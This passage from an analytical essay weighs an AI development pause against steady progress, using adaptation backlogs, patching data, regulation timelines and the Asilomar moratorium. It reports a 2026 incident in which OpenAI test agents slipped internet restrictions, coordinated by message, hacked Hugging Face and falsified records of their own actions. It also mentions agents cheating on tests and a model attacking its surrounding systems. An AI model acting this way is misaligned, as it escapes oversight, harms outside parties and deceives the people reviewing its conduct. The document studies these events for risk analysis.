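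A burst also makes it harder for each generation of AI to help align the next. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, researchers use one model to gather evidence that its successor is safe, then use the successor to assess the model after that. Supporters hope that each model will be able to do this work if the gap between generations stays small. Suppose developers introduce a new model every two months. On path E, each is 1.6 levels above the last. On path C, the gap is 4 levels after the pause. If developers instead go straight to level 12 in a single training run, level-0 AIs have to assess a model 12 levels above them. The nine-month pause gives those AIs more time to prepare but doesn't make them more capable.

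## How laws, institutions and defenders adapt to fast change

Even a model that behaves exactly as its developer intends can cause harm if the world isn't ready for it. Criminals can use it to find unrepaired holes in software, and companies can use it where no rule or inspector covers it. Societies reduce these risks by adapting. Programmers repair software, legislators write rules, agencies train inspectors, and employers and schools change what they ask of people. This work takes time and skilled people, which limits how fast they can do it. When new capability arrives faster than society can adapt, some of the work has to wait.

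### The adaptation queue

Suppose society can absorb 1.5 units of new capability a month. On path A, 1 unit arrives each month and no backlog forms. On path B, nothing arrives for nine months and then 12 units arrive in three. Society absorbs 4.5 of them by month 12, which leaves a backlog of 7.5 units. If progress then stops, the backlog takes five more months to clear. If progress continues at 1 unit a month, society can clear only 0.5 units of the backlog each month, so clearing it takes 15 months.

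Governments and companies could use the pause to raise the rate at which they adapt. At 3 units a month, the backlog in month 12 is only 3 units and clears in one month. The table adds other cases, and every row assumes that progress stops at level 12. Exposure is the sum of each month's backlog.

| Path | Rate of adaptation (units a month) | Largest backlog (units) | Months to clear it | Exposure (unit-months) |
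|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| B | 1.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 30 |
| B, rate rises during the pause | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| B, rate falls during the pause | 1 | 9 | 9 | 54 |
| B, a third of the work done in advance | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 9.3 |

Every row but the last is based on the assumption that nobody can adapt to a capability before it arrives, so the nine quiet months on path B help only if they change the rate. In reality, people can do some of the work in advance. For example, a government can give an agency the power to inspect models before it knows what the inspectors will find. Other work has to wait, such as repairing software flaws that nobody has discovered yet. If people can do a third of the work in advance, doing so takes less than three months of the pause and cuts the largest backlog by more than half. If they can do five-eighths of it in advance,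 path B leaves no backlog.

Some preparations can only be made before progress speeds up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, gives the examples of agreements to share power and reforms of slow-moving institutions. It compares technological progress at ten times the usual speed to ordinary progress in a world where everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. By the same arithmetic, the fourfold speed of path B would leave people about four hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. AI advisers could help people decide faster, but MacAskill and his co-author expect human thinking and institutional schedules to remain a bottleneck. They argue that rapid progress calls for earlier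 preparation, not that it is worse overall.

### How fast defenders repair software

Software security provides the best recent data on the backlog that forms when defenders have to adapt quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 partner organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by late May the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and repairing them. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and some open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

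The backlog has grown since then. On May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, according to the figures that Coopersmith (2026) copied in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reports and 629 patches. In a little over five months, maintainers had released 532 patches and received 3,491 new reports, and the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled to 4,458. At that rate, maintainers could patch about a fifth of them during a nine-month pause, even if nobody reported any more.

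These figures somewhat overstate the backlog. Many of the reports were recent, some flaws may have had patches that Anthropic didn't know about, and 3,225 of the reports had gone to maintainers without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. But the reported flaws are only part of the backlog. Claude models had found 37,966 candidate flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. Anthropic says this human review is what limits the rate.

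VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of repairs, with only 217 flaws fixed and just 15 of those since early September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference to how the flaws are counted. The 217 are flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the higher figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. VulnCheck, which sells data on security flaws, also doubts that the flaws matter much, because attackers have used only two of the 442 published ones that it credits to Anthropic. That is somewhat reassuring, but it is little evidence about the flaws still in the queue, since Anthropic keeps their details secret.

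Organizations were falling behind on fixing software flaws even before Mythos Preview. CyberScoop reports on a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organizations, which fully fixed 26 percent of the flaws on a US government list of those already exploited by attackers in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Organizations patched more than before, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026), but Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* puts the rise in critical flaws at the median organization at about 50 percent. When flaws arrive faster than organizations can fix them, delays grow even if the organizations patch more. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) predicted that AI-assisted discovery would add to the burden. It did, and Hendrix and Faler's *Bugmageddon?* (2026)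 reports that by mid-November 2026 the year's total of publicly disclosed flaws had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025.

An overloaded queue can also change how people work. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, now accept reports of less serious flaws only in public because they receive so many, according to Cornelißen. This saves them work but also lets attackers read the reports. Hendrix and Faler suggest that hurried patching contributed to the outages that hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and several US government agencies in November. The Associated Press reported no evidence of a common cause, although the US director of national intelligence blamed patching for the outage at the National Security Agency.

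Organizations also seem able to patch flaws faster. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7 on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, about four times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched in the five months after May. Anthropic thinks the companies were faster largely because they could change their own code directly, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who receive reports from outside. A pause would help those volunteers more if somebody also paid for more maintainers.

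Claude Mythos Preview was a jump in one kind of capability that happened without a pause. Anthropic softened its effect by giving defenders access before the public. This gave defenders some time to adapt before the capability spread, but they could start only once the model existed. After a pause, competing developers might feel less able to hold back a finished model for several months.

### How long rules take

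Laws take much longer to put in place than software patches. The European Union's AI Act is the longest-running example, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) sets out its timetable. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021. Its first prohibitions took effect in February 2025, and the last rules for high-risk AI systems are due in August 2028. Companies also need technical standards that tell them how to comply. The Commission requested these in May 2023 from Europe's standards bodies, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026.

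| Adaptation | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Patching a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview | 2 weeks on average |
| Fully fixing a flaw that attackers already exploit (2025) | 43 days (median) |
| First technical standard for the AI Act, from request to publication | 3 years 5 months |
| First prohibitions under the AI Act, from proposal to effect | About 4 years |
| All rules for high-risk AI, from proposal to effect | About 7 years, if the EU keeps to its timetable |
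| Taking a new drug through the approval process | 7 to 8 years |

The figure for drugs comes from Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which describes AI policy as at least a year behind the technology. Amodei fears that AI will overwhelm the approval system by producing many more drug candidates. In that case, the backlog would delay benefits as well as protection.

Of the tasks in the table, only patching fits into the three-month burst on path B. The AI Act would not have fitted into the preceding nine-month pause either. For slow legislation, the choice between paths A and B matters less than it first seems, because both reach level 12 in month 12. A parliament that starts work on a law for level 12 in month 0 has a year on either path. A burst mainly takes away the chance to correct the law along the way. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose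 models such as those behind ChatGPT. Lawmakers were able to add one before they finished the act in 2024 because such models became prominent during the negotiations. On path B, a parliament would spend most of its year drafting rules for models it had never seen.

### Why sudden progress weakens markets and courts

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) names market pressure and liability law, alongside legislation, as incentives for companies to be careful. Customers avoid products they know to be unsafe, and courts make companies pay for the damage they cause. Both incentives depend on experience, because customers have to learn which products fail and courts can act only after something has gone wrong.

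Askell and colleagues argue that discontinuous progress undermines both market incentives and liability. A company that suddenly moved years ahead of its rivals might gain enough power to weaken competitors or seize resources without having to satisfy customers. Liability would fail if an accident were too catastrophic for any company or insurer to pay for, or if technology moved too fast for the law to keep up. They conclude that when progress is discontinuous, measures taken before an accident, such as industry self-regulation or international oversight, may work better than penalties afterward.

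This argument doesn't fit a post-pause jump perfectly. It concerns a single company that leaps ahead, but if every company has paused, all of them will have unused chips and methods when the pause ends, and perhaps none will gain a large lead. The paper allows for this in a note that the same problem may arise when progress is continuous but rapid, since regulation and liability could still be too slow. Rapid progress would also make development more like a one-time game than a repeated one, so companies would have less reason to cooperate on safety now in the hope that their rivals would do the same later.

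Paths A and B differ most in market pressure. Between levels 9 and 12, customers have three months on path A to notice that a product is unreliable and switch, but only about three weeks on path B. A lawsuit could easily take longer than either period. A company may still be careful because it expects to lose in court years later, and this deterrent works at any speed of progress as long as the company and the court survive the accident. Liability is therefore a stronger argument against progress that takes months instead of years, with or without a pause, than against a burst in particular.

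One weakness of advance rules is that people must write them before they know what the danger looks like. Askell and colleagues warn that regulators who can't assess how risky a system is may be too strict or too lax. Amodei says Anthropic was cautious in 2023 and 2024 for the same reason. The company feared that detailed safety laws would impose pointless duties and miss the most important risks, so it supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. It now wants compulsory testing by outside experts and a government power to block dangerous models. These rules suit a jump better than a list of banned capabilities does, because legislators can decide who tests a new model and who can block it without having to predict what the model will do. But the testers could still fall behind during a burst of progress.

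### What institutions do with a pause

Supporters of a pause often expect institutions to use it to mature. They would have plenty to work on, because society is far from making full use of the AI it already has. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed in a June 2026 interview that existing models would drive an enormous wave of economic growth even if all training of new ones stopped. Irving thinks people would still be getting better at using them after ten years, though stronger models would do more and probably do it more cheaply. Irving calls this unused potential a "product overhang". It differs from the overhang behind a post-pause jump because it makes existing models more useful but doesn't help anyone build a stronger one.

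Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, agrees that models have improved faster than people have put them to use, but rejects the safety argument for slowing down. Thompson adds that slower progress would benefit the leading laboratories commercially by giving them time to let use catch up. If so, the laboratories would have a strong reason to spend a pause helping customers use their existing models.

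Society would therefore enter a pause with a backlog of existing capability to absorb. Suppose the backlog is 9 units and society can absorb 1.5 units a month. On path A, the backlog shrinks by only 0.5 units a month because new capability keeps arriving, and total exposure is 75 unit-months. On path B, society clears the backlog in the first six months, and total exposure is 57 unit-months, including the burst. With these rates, the pause reduces exposure if the starting backlog is above 6.75 units. However, this comparison treats all capabilities as equally dangerous, although the backlog after a burst would consist of the newest and strongest ones.

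Adopting AI is also different from protecting against it. A bank that gives AI agents access to its accounts during the pause also gives attackers more targets. Companies would pay for adoption even if no one were worried about AI, but much protective work, such as maintaining open-source software or training government inspectors, has no obvious customer.

A first pause might make a second one easier. Officials would have learned how to define which models a pause covers and how to check compliance, and voters would have seen that governments can slow a technology down. But using a policy once can also create opposition to it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments learned how to develop and distribute vaccines quickly, but many people became more hostile to lockdowns. If nothing alarming happened during an AI pause, some people would conclude that it had worked and others that it had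 been unnecessary.

Funding is also harder to get during a pause. A government that hires AI inspectors may cut their budget if they have no new models to inspect for nine months. If less funding slows adaptation, the pause will have made society less prepared for the burst.

Institutions don't always use extra time well, and the EU is a recent example. In 2026, it postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, partly because the standards were not ready. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the accompanying changes to the law were more cosmetic than real and that the EU had mainly gained time. Raposo objects that the act regulates too much, so people who want stricter rules may be less disappointed. The delay also differed from an AI pause because it held back the rules while AI continued to advance.

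### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists made more productive use of their pause in recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s. An experiment planned by Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, prompted the first Asilomar conference on biological risks in 1973, according to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Participants in another conference that year decided to make their concerns public. *A Controversy On Tape* recounts that Berg and other leading molecular biologists published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* in 1974 calling for a voluntary moratorium. The moratorium was to last until an international conference had assessed the risks, so it had a clear task and an approximate end from the start.

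The letter appeared in July 1974, and the second Asilomar conference met from February 24 to 27, 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). In those seven months, the scientists wanted to know whether the experiments were dangerous, but the obvious way to find out was to run them, a problem AI researchers would recognise. *Trust in Science* quotes one participant, Philippe Kourilsky, who described the analysis of benefits and hazards as locked in "concentric circles of ignorance".

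The conference recommended containment. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* summarises its two principles: scientists should make containment an essential part of an experiment's design, and they should match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. The participants sorted experiments into classes and assigned each a level of containment. Physical containment meant barriers and careful laboratory practice, while biological containment meant using microbes, and carriers for the foreign DNA, that were unlikely to survive or spread outside the laboratory. The participants knew that their risk estimates were partly guesswork, and *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* explains that they expected to reassess both the risks and the containment as knowledge improved.

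At the Asilomar conference, seven months after the letter, scientists were able to agree on principles and a classification, but suitable safer microbes were not yet available, so the conference recommended developing them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) did not issue detailed guidelines until June 1976, almost two years after the letter. That year it also approved χ1776, a strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that Roy Curtiss's laboratory had deliberately weakened. In the meantime, scientists could resume many experiments under the Asilomar rules, but the experiments they judged most dangerous had to wait. The NIH began to loosen its guidelines in the late 1970s as experience accumulated.

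When work resumed, an experiment could go ahead only once a laboratory had the containment required for that class of experiment, so the riskiest work could not get far ahead of the safeguards. On path B, by contrast, developers move through 12 levels as fast as their chips allow, whether or not anyone has finished adapting to those levels.

The biologists also had advantages that AI regulators would lack. Microbiologists already knew how to handle dangerous organisms, so the conference could borrow their methods, even though most of the people doing the new experiments were biochemists with less of this experience. Scientists organised the moratorium themselves, before gene cloning had become a large industry. Yi describes how a cloning experiment by Mertz's fellow student John Morrow, with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, increased the tension between safety and commercial interests. AI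 companies already have billions of dollars at stake, and their containment methods are less dependable. OpenAI's agents, for example, escaped from a test environment.

A nine-month pause in AI development could plausibly produce a classification like Asilomar's, with a required level of testing and security for each class of model. Most of the inspectors, secure facilities and software repairs would not be ready until after the pause, and developers could avoid advancing faster than these safeguards only by resuming in stages.

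## Whether warning signs arrive in time to act

Resuming in stages works only if people can tell when a stage has become dangerous. A warning sign is an incident or test result that reveals a danger before it can cause a catastrophe. For a sign to help, it has to appear, and people have to recognize what it means and act on it in time. But a danger may stay hidden until it does great damage, staff may mistake a real sign for a technical fault, or a company may understand the danger but have too little time to respond.

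### How speed shortens the warning period

Suppose a dangerous behavior first appears in a mild form at level 9 and could be catastrophic from level 12. Between those levels, warnings come at random at an average rate of 0.5 a month, so the chance of at least one in m months is 1 − e^(−0.5m). Path A spends three months in this band and has a 78 percent chance of producing a warning. Path B crosses it in about three weeks, so its chance is 31 percent.

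A warning can also come too late. If acting on it takes two months, the warning on path A must come within the first month, which has a 39 percent chance of happening. On path B, even a warning on the first day would leave too little time. The same is true of path C, which crosses the band in six weeks. Path E leaves enough time in 58 percent of cases.

These figures assume that the number of warnings depends only on how much time passes. It might instead depend on how widely people use the models, since each extra copy could misbehave where someone can see it. After a pause, companies would have plenty of spare chips to run a new model on. If the new models on path B get four times as much use each month as those on path A, warnings on B come at a rate of 2 a month, and B becomes as likely as A to produce one. The table shows the chance of a warning that leaves enough time to act.

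| Time needed to act | Path A | Path B | Path B with four times the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 31% | 78% |
| Half a month | 71% | 12% | 39% |
| Two months | 39% | 0% | 0% |

Wider use closes the gap in the first row but doesn't lengthen the burst. Only a faster response can help when the burst is short, and the first response can be a stopgap. A developer who stops training within days keeps the frontier inside the band and can then spend months on the full fix.

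The table also assumes that people recognize every warning immediately. Any delay in recognizing one adds to the time needed to act, and in the main case of 2026 that delay was long.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI used only for internal research. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it intended the agents to work separately and without free access to the internet. Some of their tasks were impossible, and many agents looked for ways to cheat.

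The first signs had appeared two months earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in a training run tried to get around the internet restrictions on May 8, and another left a message for other agents on May 12. By May 26, some agents had reached the internet without permission. Around that time, an internal team noticed the messages and the internet access.

On June 27, a security alert led staff to similar activity in a hacking test, but the responders on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4, the agents overloaded an internal service and it failed. Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, took it offline and closed the weaknesses they knew about. The leaders of the response did not realize how much the agents were communicating, and testing resumed on July 7.

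The agents were back on the internet the next day and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and made the connection on July 20.

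The warning had come by late May, but OpenAI took about eight weeks to recognize it, and by then the agents had attacked another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and concedes that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

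METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behavior with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI between July 29 and August 16. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and more than 50 found the main message board within a few hours of its first message. This supports the idea that warnings can depend on the amount of use, because a developer can fit heavy use into a few days.

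The investigation mainly covered the week of the attack. It left out the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's response, so the account of the missed signs comes only from OpenAI.

METR also found a reason to worry that later warnings will be hard to recognize. The agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, but human investigators rely on the same records. Agents that were better at falsifying records, and tried to deceive people, could leave much less evidence.

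### How quickly people responded

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it almost immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and delayed its largest planned training run for longer.

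OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns, according to Fortune (2026). Besides the breach, it was responding to a finding that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have "Critical" hacking abilities, the level at which its own policy called for a pause. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face.

The "Pacing the Frontier" petition appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. Its signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. It asked for the tools to slow development but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Its main concern was AI that designs its own successors, which Anthropic had warned about in June, so the breach probably added urgency to an existing worry.

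The next table counts the days from July 11, when the agents first broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Days after the breach began |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face makes the intrusion public | 5 |
| July 20 | OpenAI identifies its own agents as the likely source and begins containment | 9 |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | 10 |
| July 28 | Laboratory employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | 17 |
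| July 29 | The METR and Redwood investigators arrive at OpenAI | 18 |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces its two-week training pause | 38 |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | 46 |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts its large training run under new safety requirements | 48 |
| September 4 | State legislators call for an agreement between laboratories | 55 |

The training pause began well before OpenAI announced it. Altman had already said in late July that the breach forced the company to pause training, Axios reported.

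Other laboratories were slower to commit. In mid-August, the technology writer M.G. Siegler wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) that the frontier looked "sort of paused" because Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back, but noted that there was no formal agreement. In September, Amodei gave the incident as one of two reasons for slowing down and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. That month, legislators behind several state AI safety laws were still urging the laboratories to agree on a joint framework, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026).

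Containing the failure at one company took hours or days after it was recognized, adding new safeguards took several weeks, and coordinating between companies took longer than the eight weeks in the table. Whether this was fast enough depends on how soon a similar failure could be catastrophic. In September, Amodei worried that a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, which would be roughly 10 to 16 months after the first signs in late May.

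If progress had been four times as fast, as on path B, the same increase in capability would have taken 2.5 to 4 months. OpenAI needed about three months from those first signs to restart its large run with new safeguards. Its response might have come just in time, but an industry-wide agreement would almost certainly have come too late. Amodei's estimate is a guess by someone arguing for a slowdown, and it already assumes that progress is accelerating. A longer estimate would mean more time to respond, even during a burst.

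### Tests that fill up in one generation

A test can reveal a danger before it causes an accident. OpenAI's warning about Astra came from a test, and the company acted on it much faster than on the signs from May. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a few days of evaluations that led the company to conclude, on the night of August 6, that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. OpenAI announced this conclusion and a slowdown in Astra's development the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

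OpenAI probably responded faster to the test because it had defined the danger being measured in advance and had a written policy for responding to it. The signs in May came from ordinary training runs in which nobody had planned for agents that sent each other messages.

Testing can also keep up with a burst if developers wait for each result before they continue, but the tests have to be the right difficulty. A test that is too easy stops distinguishing between models, and one that is too hard shows no progress until a model suddenly passes it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had both problems in 2026 with its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks it uses to measure whether models can break in without human help.

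| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

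The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed half of the steps on average. These partial results were a useful warning because they showed that models were getting close before one succeeded.

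Zero Energy gave much less warning. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has stronger security and that its designers did not plant a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, and its successor always did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). With no success rate in between, the test could show that models had passed a threshold but gave little sign that they were approaching it.

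AISI published this result almost three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The result was a late warning about that model, although OpenAI had found the danger in its own tests before release. It also overstates what the public could do with the model, because AISI tested it with its safeguards against hacking turned off and on a network with no active defenders.

The Russian security journalist Antipov (2026), in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*, reports that AISI's cyber range took five months to build, while GPT-6.2's fastest run through it took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At that rate, a team of testers could build two such ranges during the year on path A, but could not finish one during the three-month burst on path B. They could build one and most of another during the nine-month halt, but they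 would have to guess how hard to make them.

Trends in test results can also provide warning of what the next model may be able to do, but here too AISI had trouble keeping up. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded even the faster trend. The two models also solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so AISI could no longer measure their limits precisely.

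A pause would make these trends even less reliable. On path B, neither the almost flat results during the halt nor the trend before it would predict the burst. Testers could predict it better by estimating what the unused chips and methods made possible, but they would need information that companies usually keep secret.

### Whether a pause produces its own warnings

One reply to this argument is that existing models would continue to produce warnings during a pause, and there is good evidence for this. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all major AI companies when OpenAI disclosed the breach. In early August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system after a testing company made a configuration error, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office.

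Researchers can also find dangers in old models by designing better tests. After the breach, OpenAI gave models some of the hardest hacking tasks along with an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took the opportunity in 56 percent of tests with its production safeguards off.

How much this helps depends on where the pause begins. In the example, a halt at level 0 produces no warnings about the danger between levels 9 and 12, however long it lasts. If developers halt for nine months at level 9, just inside the warning band, the chance of at least one warning is 99 percent, and in 97 percent of cases it comes at least two months before progress resumes. A pause therefore gives more warning than steady progress of dangers that existing models already show in a mild form, even if it ends in a burst. The agents' behavior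 in July suggests that some dangers of losing control are now of this kind. The burst is still a problem for dangers that first appear in stronger models.

A warning may also cause the pause. People have then already recognized at least one danger and started to act on it, and they have more time after the warning than they would have had without a pause. OpenAI's experience fits this pattern, as it used the time to isolate its test systems better, extend its monitoring and change its training methods. GPT-6 Astra made no attempts to attack the surrounding systems in the new test.

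That result is encouraging, but the test checks for a repeat of one known failure, and OpenAI writes that future incidents may not resemble this one. OpenAI's confidence also did not last long after it resumed. Within a week of Astra's release, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Pachocki as saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

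Slow progress also has a weakness, because people can get used to small incidents. If agents cheat on tests every week and nothing terrible follows, staff may start to treat cheating as a routine fault. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, where people saw signs in May, June and early July but continued testing each time. Most of the cheating OpenAI had seen before involved simple shortcuts, such as finding answers on public websites. But poor communication could explain the delay equally well, since the team that noticed the messages in May did not handle the failure in July.

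Habituation to warnings would have to be severe to cancel the advantage of steady progress. If warnings depend on time, path A (steady progress) produces four times as many on average as path B (a pause, then a jump). People on A could then overlook three-quarters of their warnings and still be as likely to recognize at least one as people on B who overlook none. The advantage is smaller if wider use makes warnings more frequent on B.

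Developers can also rely less on the judgment of people who have seen many harmless alerts. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On June 27, the test could continue unless someone decided to stop it.

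## Whether delay matters more than smoothness

A burst of progress leaves less time to notice a danger and respond to it, but the pause before the burst postpones the danger. On path C, which has a nine-month halt and a partial catch-up, developers reach level 2 eight months later than on path A, and level 12 three months later. If researchers use the extra months to make AI safer, each step is less dangerous by the time developers take it. The pause helps overall if this work reduces the danger more than taking the steps faster increases it.

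### The five paths with safety research included

The earlier comparison of step hazard assumed that nobody learns anything about safety. Suppose instead that safety knowledge grows steadily and halves the step hazard every 12 months. In month t,

hazard per month = 0.01 × v^z × 2^(−t/12)

where v is the speed of progress and z is the speed exponent. The 0.01 and the halving time are illustrative, and the formula leaves out state hazard. Adding it up until each path reaches level 12 gives these totals:

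| Path | Course | Cumulative step hazard, z = 1 | Cumulative step hazard, z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No pause, 1 unit a month | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| B | Nine months' halt, then 4 a month | 0.066 | 0.262 |
| C | Nine months' halt, then 2 a month | 0.060 | 0.121 |
| D | Nine months' halt, then 1 a month | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| E | No halt, 0.8 a month | 0.080 | 0.064 |

Path D is the safest in both columns because it has the full nine months of delay and no jump. Its total is about 0.035 lower than path A's, which is the effect of the delay at an unchanged speed. Catching up, as on path C, adds back about 0.009 if z is 1, only because developers reach the higher levels sooner than on D. If z is 2, catching up adds about 0.07, twice the reduction from the delay.

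The same split works for each step separately. Compared with path A, a pause multiplies the hazard of a step by

s^(z − 1) × 2^(−d/12)

where s is how many times faster developers take the step and d is how many months later. The left-hand factor is the cost of speed and the right-hand one is the gain from delay. On path C, s is always 2, while d shrinks from nine months at the bottom to three at the top, with an average of six. Six months is half a halving time, which is enough to offset the extra speed as long as z is below about 1.5. On path B, developers go four times as fast and the average delay is only 4.5 months, so the pause helps only if z is below about 1.2.

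Path E, a steady slowdown, reaches level 12 in the same month as path C, and C is safer only if z is below about 1.3. C can be safer because developers take no steps until researchers have had nine months to prepare, whereas on E developers take many of the early steps with little safety knowledge.

Catch-up also shortens the delay as capability rises, so the delay helps least at the highest levels. If only the steps above level 9 were dangerous, path C would be safer than A only for z below about 1.3, and safer than E only for z below about 1.1.

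These results assume that researchers learn as fast during the halt as they do while capability is rising. If they learned nothing until progress resumed, path D would be no safer than A, and C would be worse than A even at z = 1, with a total of 0.101. At z = 1, C is safer than A only if researchers learn during the halt at more than about 30 percent of their usual rate. That threshold rises to about 64 percent at z = 1.25 and nearly 100 percent at z = 1.5. The research on Claude's blackmail problem suggests that existing models can keep researchers busy for nine months, but the rate of learning would probably fall in a longer halt.

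### The argument against worrying about overhang

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay from August 2023, argues that delay matters more. It treats the delay as the direct effect of a pause and the burst as a secondary one, and says people should start out doubting that a secondary effect is larger than the direct one. That starting assumption is reasonable but not conclusive, since the secondary effect in the example is larger whenever z is above 1.5.

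The essay also separates two claims that people often confuse. One is that an overhang makes a pause harmful, and the other is that it makes a pause less helpful than it looks. At z = 1.25, path C has a total of 0.072. Catch-up cancels more than half of the gain from delay, but the pause still lowers the risk.

The essay argues that a pause is harmful only if two things are true. Most progress on alignment must come from studying models that are close to superhuman, and the rebound must be so fast that researchers know less when models reach a given level of capability than they would have without the pause. The essay sets the first condition aside and disputes the second. It compares gaining one point of capability in each of ten periods with gaining nothing for nine periods and then ten points in the last. Someone who prefers the smooth path assumes three things.

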